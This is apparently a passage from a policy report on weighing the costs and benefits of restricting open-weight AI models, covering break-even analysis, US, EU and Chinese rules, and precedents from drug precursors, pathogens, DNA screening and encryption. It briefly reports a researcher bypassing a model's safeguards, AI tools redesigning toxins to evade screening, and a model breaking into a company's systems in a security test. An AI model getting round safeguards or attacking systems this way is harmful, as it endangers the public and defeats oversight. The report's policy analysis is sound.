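Officials value lives using a measure called the value of a statistical life, on which Weitzman modelled the worth of civilisation. If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, and each would pay 130 dollars to remove it, together they would pay 13 million dollars to prevent one expected death. Much of the American evidence comes from wages, because employers have to pay more for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used 13.7 million dollars for 2024. British officials rely more on surveys and use roughly 2 million pounds, so they would put a value several times lower on the deaths from the same attack.

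For ordinary crime, officials multiply the number of offences by an average cost. In *The Economic and Social Costs of Crime* (2018), Britain's Home Office added up what people spend to guard against crime, what victims lose, and what the police and courts spend afterwards. It put the cost of a fraud against an individual at 1,290 pounds, so preventing 100,000 such frauds would be worth about 129 million pounds. An analyst valuing a restriction on AI models also needs to know how many frauds it would prevent, which is much harder to find out.

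American agencies follow Circular A-4, instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In the 2003 version, the office told agencies to value effects in money where they can, count them in other units where they can't, and describe the rest in words. It also told them to discount future effects at 3 and 7 per cent a year. In November 2023 it lowered the main rate to 2 per cent and let agencies give extra weight to poorer people's gains and losses. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke that revision and bring back the 2003 version.

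These instructions apply to major regulations. Officials can write a report or set up a voluntary programme without such analysis, which helps explain why the decisions on open weights contain so few figures.

### NTIA recommends monitoring

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. Open weights must make the risk greater than closed weights would. The risk must also be greater than the risk from search engines, smaller models and other existing technology. Future open models must add to the risk from those already in circulation.

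This is close to the comparison Kapoor and colleagues recommended, and it has the same weakness, since many small increases can add up. But NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds and track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. The government could still restrict future models if the risks NTIA had described came to "sufficiently outweigh the benefits". NTIA discussed weapons, computer attacks and the benefits to defenders in words rather than numbers, and said marginal risks and benefits were "extremely difficult" to quantify.

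That caution was easier to defend in 2024, when NTIA could write that no existing model gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. But the agency also recognised that evidence for a restriction might appear only after somebody had released a dangerous model. A government that monitors models after release can use what it learns only to restrict later ones, unlike the planner who waited in the earlier two-year example.

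### The January 2025 rule

Six months later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on some model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied to certain advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 calculations in training. It exempted all published weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. That makes sense as a judgement about marginal risk, because a foreign buyer denied such a model could download a better one.

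Because published weights were exempt, a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to release them to everyone. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the controls largely symbolic. American officials had faced a similar problem with encryption software in the 1990s.

BIS justified the exemption by stating that the economic and social benefits of publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", partly because the best open models were then less capable than the best closed ones. The word "currently" left room for a different answer later, but the statement doesn't show how far the benefits exceeded the risks. Suppose open models brought 20 billion dollars of benefits a year. If they did 1 billion of harm, they could become many times more dangerous before the answer changed, but if they did 19 billion, one better model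 might be enough to change it.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries, not a new estimate of misuse.

### A test that leaves out open weights

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, to create a voluntary testing programme. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, which could give defenders access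 first, as in Project Glasswing. The order does not allow the programme to be used to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

Like other laboratory tests, the benchmark can't show how many people would misuse a model. It also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone engineer a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The government's testing centre, CAISI, has a separate voluntary programme that also considers chemical and biological weapons, according to Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*.

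In early August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the new programme would leave out open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described an exemption for American companies' open models and said the White House had no plans to publish the framework. A week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a report that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) shows that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials had made the change.

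If the exemption stands, it leaves out the models for which a pre-release test is worth most. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing 1.2 billion dollars of harm a year for three years. If the model is hosted and the provider withdraws it after a month, the harm is 100 million dollars, or an expected 2 million. If the weights are public, the harm is 3.6 billion dollars, or an expected 72 million. A test that reliably revealed the danger would therefore be worth up to 36 times as much for the open model, provided the developer acted on the result.

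An exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their models' weights, since publishing would spare them the review. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta as an example. The company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test the second model less rigorously than the first. He attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by the chip company Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which were fighting possible restrictions on Chinese open models.

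Critics reply that testing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, but this understates the difference, because a closed model's provider can ban users who do. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the altered model, which is a better answer.

MacCarthy would also ban models that fail, and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the American cloud companies. That would hinder opportunistic misusers, but sophisticated adversaries could use computers abroad. He therefore wants the United States to seek an agreement with China.

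### Bills and promises

Congress has also been working on several bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original plan would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years. By December, co-author Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to block only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Better incident reports would help officials value misuse of hosted models, because they could show how often misuse succeeds and how much damage it does.

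Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That power could stop a hosted service but not downloaded copies of a model.

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but a swindler can use an American open model as easily as a Chinese one. The US government may have other reasons to distrust a foreign supplier, such as fear of hidden flaws.

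The White House has relied on promises. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that six companies signed an accord in September 2026 on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, and that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and aim for board reviews by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines set when people will check the models, but the auditors will still have to judge how much risk is acceptable.

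### European and British assessments

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that bringing a typical high-risk system worth 170,000 euros into line with the law would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros to verify compliance. It described the benefits to safety and people's rights mainly in words, not money. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later, so we can't use the Commission's figures to estimate what restricting open weights would be worth.

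British officials used a more helpful method, break-even analysis, in their 2022 impact assessment of the Online Safety Bill, which regulates services such as social media. They estimated the cost of harms including online child abuse and cyberstalking, then asked how far those harms would have to fall for the bill's benefits to equal its costs. Circular A-4 recommends this method when an agency can't put a monetary value on important effects.

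### Working backwards from the cost

Suppose a restriction on open weights costs 2 billion dollars a year and is meant to prevent an attack that would kill 10,000 people. At 13 million dollars per death, the attack would do 130 billion dollars of harm. If C is the yearly cost, N the number of deaths and V the value of preventing one, the restriction breaks even when it lowers the yearly probability of an attack by

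C / (N × V) = 2 billion / 130 billion ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. That is the same as preventing one such attack every 65 years on average. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Fall in yearly probability needed to break even (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| The restriction costs $500 million | 0.4 |
| The restriction costs $5 billion | 3.8 |
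| The attack kills 1,000 people | 15.4 |
| The attack kills 100,000 people | 0.15 |
| Each death counts as $3 million, close to the British value | 6.7 |
| Each death counts as $26 million | 0.8 |
| The attack also does $70 billion of other damage | 1.0 |

The required fall is proportional to the cost and inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The number of deaths usually matters most, because analysts can reasonably disagree about it by a factor of 100 or more, while the British and American values of a life differ only by a factor of about five.

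The required fall depends on how a regulator measures the yearly cost of losing open models. If the regulator used Nagle and Yue's estimate of $24.8 billion in possible savings, the required fall would be 19 percentage points. But most of that sum is a transfer, and under Circular A-4 agencies should keep transfers separate from costs. Nagle and Yue's much smaller estimate of what users would pay to replace open models gives a required fall of only 0.3 to 0.9 points, but it leaves out the value of privacy, research and local control.

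The restriction's other effects also belong in the calculation. If it prevented 500 million dollars of fraud a year, its net cost would be 1.5 billion dollars and the required fall would be 1.2 points. If it instead left defenders less prepared, and ordinary computer attacks did 1 billion dollars more damage as a result, the required fall would be 2.3 points.

The discount rate makes no difference when costs and benefits come in the same year, but it matters a great deal when a government pays now to prevent harm much later, for example by stopping the release of a model whose copies would circulate for decades. The next table assumes a single payment of $2 billion today to reduce the chance of the same attack 20 years from now.

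| Discount rate | Value today of the $130 billion loss | Fall in probability needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (2023 revision) | $87 billion | 2.3 |
| 3% (2003 version) | $72 billion | 2.8 |
| 7% (2003 version) | $34 billion | 6.0 |

Returning to the 2003 circular therefore makes restrictions of this kind harder to justify, especially at its higher rate.

### Was the risk that large to begin with?

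A fall of 1.5 percentage points is harder to achieve when the yearly chance of the attack is low. If that chance is 10 per cent, the restriction has to remove about 15 per cent of the risk. If it is 2 per cent, the restriction has to remove 77 per cent. If it is 1 per cent, a fall of 1.5 points is impossible, so even a restriction that removed all the risk would cost more than it is worth.

A restriction is less likely to break even when attackers can use another model instead. Suppose 70 per cent of the risk comes from sophisticated adversaries who would switch. The restriction can then remove at most 30 per cent of the risk, so the yearly chance of an attack would have to be above 5 per cent for the restriction to break even.

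The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart made a similar criticism of American counterterrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They argued that officials focused on worst cases and neglected how unlikely they were. They estimated that the United States was spending about 75 billion dollars a year more on homeland security than before the September 2001 attacks. They assumed that this spending reduced the risk by 45 per cent, and that a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 would have done 100 million dollars of damage. The extra spending would then be worthwhile only if there would otherwise be 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

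Larger attacks lower that number, but not enough to justify the spending. With a loss of 130 billion dollars per attack, the same calculation requires about 1.3 attacks a year. The attacks of September 2001, the deadliest terrorist attacks on record, killed nearly 3,000 people. An official who defends the restriction in the example is claiming that it alone would prevent an attack more than three times as deadly every 65 years.

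In a 2008 paper, Mueller and Stewart also compared security measures, estimating that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while armed marshals on flights cost $180 million. A restriction on open weights could likewise pass the break-even test and still be a poor use of $2 billion a year if spending the same money on vaccine factories or software repairs would save more lives.

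Their criticism is strongest for familiar kinds of attack. Past terrorists didn't have AI models that could help them engineer a virus, so the record may understate the danger. A virus could also kill far more than 10,000 people. If it killed a million, the restriction would need to lower the yearly probability of an attack by only 0.015 percentage points, or prevent one attack in 6,500 years. No laboratory trial or list of past incidents could reveal such a small change, so officials would have to judge for themselves whether the restriction achieved it.

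## What do controls on other dual-use goods show?

Officials can use break-even analysis to estimate how much risk a restriction on AI models would have to remove, but not whether it would remove that much. Governments have restricted other useful but dangerous goods for decades, and researchers have measured the results in a few cases.

### Two suppliers and eighteen months

Illegal producers make methamphetamine from ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients in ordinary medicines. American distributors of these chemicals have to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, keep records and report suspicious orders. In the 1990s Congress extended the record-keeping rules to a form of ephedrine it had exempted, and let the agency cancel a registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than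 half of the chemicals going into the illegal trade.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months.

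There was no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The gains were mostly to the users' own health, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to reduce misuse externalities.

A temporary shortage may still be more useful with AI than with drugs. The harm from drugs returns when the supply recovers, but software flaws that people repair during a delay in access to AI stay repaired.

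American states later limited pharmacy sales of cold medicines. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, but finds no evidence that people used less of the drug. Dealers could sell imported methamphetamine instead. Some producers also got round the limits by sending groups of people to buy the permitted amount each, much as a company can open many accounts to copy a hosted model. After Mexico restricted imports of the same chemicals in 2008 and 2009, small American laboratories became more common again.

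### Vetted scientists and fewer papers per dollar

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Congress tightened the rules after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. A laboratory must register before holding a listed agent, its staff must pass a background check, and inspectors visit the laboratory. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the law bars people with criminal records and visitors from certain countries, among others, from access to these agents.

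In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined whether the two laws had damaged research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover. *Pathogen Security*, a review of such rules, gives their figures.

| | Papers per million dollars before 2002 | Papers per million dollars after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
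|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of research on the listed agents. If we divide by the rise for *Klebsiella* to adjust for general research trends, the cost of a paper rose 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Even those figures probably overstate the burden of the rules. Funding for biodefence grew quickly after 2001, and much of it may have paid for work that produces few papers, such as building laboratories or developing vaccines. *Pathogen Security* similarly objects that the comparison ignores what kind of research people were doing. The total number of papers on both agents also rose, so the field didn't shrink.

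Nobody has measured how many attacks the rules prevented. A background check also does little to stop an insider with a clean record. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from an American army scientist who was authorised to work with the bacterium.

### Chemicals from the hardware shop

Many homemade bombs contain chemicals that people also use for cleaning, gardening or bleaching hair. Since February 2021, EU Regulation 2019/1148 has barred members of the public from having certain of these chemicals above set concentrations, although national governments can license some of them. Businesses and farmers can still buy them. Sellers must ask business customers for identification, their trade and the intended use, keep the answers for 18 months, and report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Online marketplaces must also watch for suspicious sales.

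The evidence on results is limited. In 2017 the European Commission reviewed an earlier, weaker version of the regulation and concluded that fewer of these chemicals were available to the public and that the police were receiving more reports. However, the bombers who attacked Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 made their explosives from such chemicals while that version was in force. We cannot tell from this how many bombings there would have been without the regulation.

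More data may not help much, because bombings are rare. Suppose a rule cuts the expected number of bombings in a region from two a year to one. There is still a 26 per cent chance of two or more in the next year, and an observer could easily conclude that the rule had failed. Dobkin and Nicosia could study thousands of hospital visits, but an official restricting AI to prevent an engineered epidemic might have no events to count.

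### DNA by post

Biologists can order custom DNA online. Many of the companies that make it compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, and check the customer. If an order matches, an employee asks what the DNA is for and can refuse to fill the order. The provider of a hosted model does something quite similar when a classifier flags a request and the provider checks who sent it.

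Much of this screening has been voluntary. In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The United States began 2026 with no law requiring every seller to screen. A Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require this, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

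In a worrying test of the system in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. The companies broke no law, because select agent rules cover the complete virus but not the fragments.

In a second test, reported in *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software no longer recognised many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. A seller that installs such an update applies it to every later order. The provider of a hosted model can update its filters in the same way.

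### Encryption and the printed book

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it at home but needed a licence to export it, and officials readily approved only weak versions, typically with keys 40 bits long. A key of that length has about a trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible values on about 250 idle computers.

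US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. A free program called PGP reached the internet in 1991 and quickly spread abroad. Its supporters later printed the source code as a book, which the rules allowed them to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Online shops and banks also needed encryption that customers could trust, and a federal appeals panel had ruled that the controls on source code violated free speech. In January 2000, the government dropped most of the restrictions.

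Estimates of the cost to American companies differ widely. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government, estimated lost sales of at least a few hundred million dollars a year. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast losses of 35 to 96 billion dollars over five years, or about 7 to 19 billion a year.

Some of the damage appeared long after the controls had gone. Many websites had supported the weak keys so that they would work with foreign browsers, and never removed that support. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick 8.4 per cent of the million most popular secure websites into using the weak keys. American websites were among those exposed, even though American users had never needed the weak version.

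Export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption because most people use whatever comes with their software, but a spy who wanted PGP could download it. The controls therefore restrained mostly casual users, who rarely threatened national security, and left honest customers abroad less well protected.

### Which precedents fit a model?

The five regimes differ in ways that determine whether they are a useful guide to AI models. A good is easier to control when it is physical, gets used up, comes from a few traceable suppliers and has no foreign substitute. Control is also easier when a supplier can refuse to sell again to a buyer who misused the good.

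| Good | Physical and used up? | Traceable? | Few suppliers? | Foreign substitutes? | Can suppliers refuse later sales? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine precursors | Yes | Through sales records | Yes, in 1995 | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous pathogens | Physical, but samples can multiply | Through stock records | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a stolen sample can multiply |
| Explosives precursors | Yes | Through sales records | No | Yes | Yes |
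| Synthetic DNA | Physical, but laboratories can copy it | Through orders | Fairly few | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption software | No | Hardly | No | Yes | No |
| Hosted model | No, but each answer uses computing power | Through the provider's logs | Yes, for the best models | Yes, some months behind | Yes |
| Published weights | No | Hardly | Few developers, many copies | Yes | No |

DNA screening is the best precedent for hosted access because in both cases a company sees each request, can ask who sent it, and can refuse the next one. The explosives regulation is also useful, mainly because it requires shops to report suspicious purchases, which lets the police connect a customer's visits to several shops. AI providers face a similar problem, since a customer banned by one can usually open an account with another.

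Encryption software is the best precedent for weights that are already public, because both are files that anyone can copy. It is a poorer guide to the decision to publish. A small team could write good encryption software in the 1990s, so 35 countries came to have their own products. Training one of the most capable AI models requires spending a great deal on chips, and so far nearly all of those models come from companies in the United States and China. The US and Chinese governments could therefore prevent most releases of dangerous weights if both wanted to.

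The select-agent rules resemble a tier in which vetted researchers download a model and promise to keep it safe, rather than hosted access or published weights. But a laboratory can discover a theft when it finds a vial missing, while an inventory check would not reveal a copied file because the original stays in place.

The closure of the two ephedrine suppliers is closer to restricting the chips that developers need to train a model, since chips are also physical goods from a small number of suppliers. It doesn't match either form of access to a finished model.

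### An export order for a hosted model

In 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models that had never left their provider's servers. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

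According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the order followed a report from an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the same method affected models already on the market for months. If so, the order removed little marginal risk. Reddie also asks what counts as an export when a model's weights stay in the country and only its answers cross the border. The Commerce Department had previously treated transferring a model's weights abroad as an export, but not providing access to a hosted model.

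Two weeks later the department let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. The episode showed that a government can withdraw a hosted model almost at once, and it showed customers the risk of relying on one. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* quotes President Macron's warning to American leaders about a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". A foreign hospital that lost access for three weeks has a good reason to download a Chinese model next time, since the United States can't switch it off.

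American export law generally doesn't restrict published software, and the January 2025 rule on model weights didn't cover published weights either. The law is therefore strongest against models with unpublished weights, which are easiest to control anyway. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

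### Beijing's draft licences

An American ban on publishing weights would not bind Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models, so its effect would depend heavily on what the Chinese government allows. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government hasn't decided. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Webster thinks Beijing could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, and so must have considered the risk acceptable. The releases win users and goodwill for China abroad, and help companies that have too few chips to serve all their customers themselves.

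Webster doubts that Chinese officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, since the government already watches how people in China communicate. He thinks attacks on Chinese computer systems are more likely to change the officials' minds.

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the draft, which would ban exports of certain tools that write malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities. Foreigners could still use such a model through its provider's servers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert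 control over key tech* (2026) reports that the ministry gave misuse as a reason, citing the danger of attacks on infrastructure and government systems.

The first threshold would change little for now. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest training runs in China have used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the limit. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed 2 trillion parameters. But developers can choose a model's size, so they could stay just below 2 trillion.

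The draft has a much larger gap, since it exempts technology that is already public, including published weights, and allows automatic licences for open-source releases. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether these licences would be extra paperwork or a real way to control open models. If officials approve every application, the rule would resemble the American one that let people export PGP as a book. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. That would increase the danger in the short run.

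In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. But exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies, and some developers have become more careful. In November, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba had introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their latest models' ability to attack computers.

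Removing a skill before release suits open weights better than training a model to refuse, since a user can't recover the skill just by stripping out the refusals. Someone with the right data and enough computing power could still retrain the model to do it, and models already in circulation keep the skills they have. Ding and Anderson also relay a report from the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Such evidence of real crimes committed with an open model was missing in 2024, but the report doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

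### Controlling the chips instead

The United States can reach Chinese developers indirectly, through the American technology in the chips they use. Developers that can't import the best chips have rented them in other countries. On 19 November the Commerce Department moved to close that route, and formally withdrew the January 2025 rule at the same time. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. The limit is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

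VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was already late, and that the rule could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the company's major releases might come more than a year apart, instead of about every six months, if it lost all its computing power abroad. At that pace, the best Moonshot model anyone could download would be more than six months old on average, instead of about three. The extra months could help defenders who need them to install patches, but Moonshot isn't the only developer of open models.

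Limiting chips is a crude way to reduce misuse, because it delays a model that helps chemists as much as one that helps extortionists. Chips also aren't used up the way ephedrine is, so developers keep the ones they have already bought. A shortage also gives developers a reason to find other suppliers. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese company Huawei to train models on its chips, and an analyst told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether those chips can sustain long training runs.
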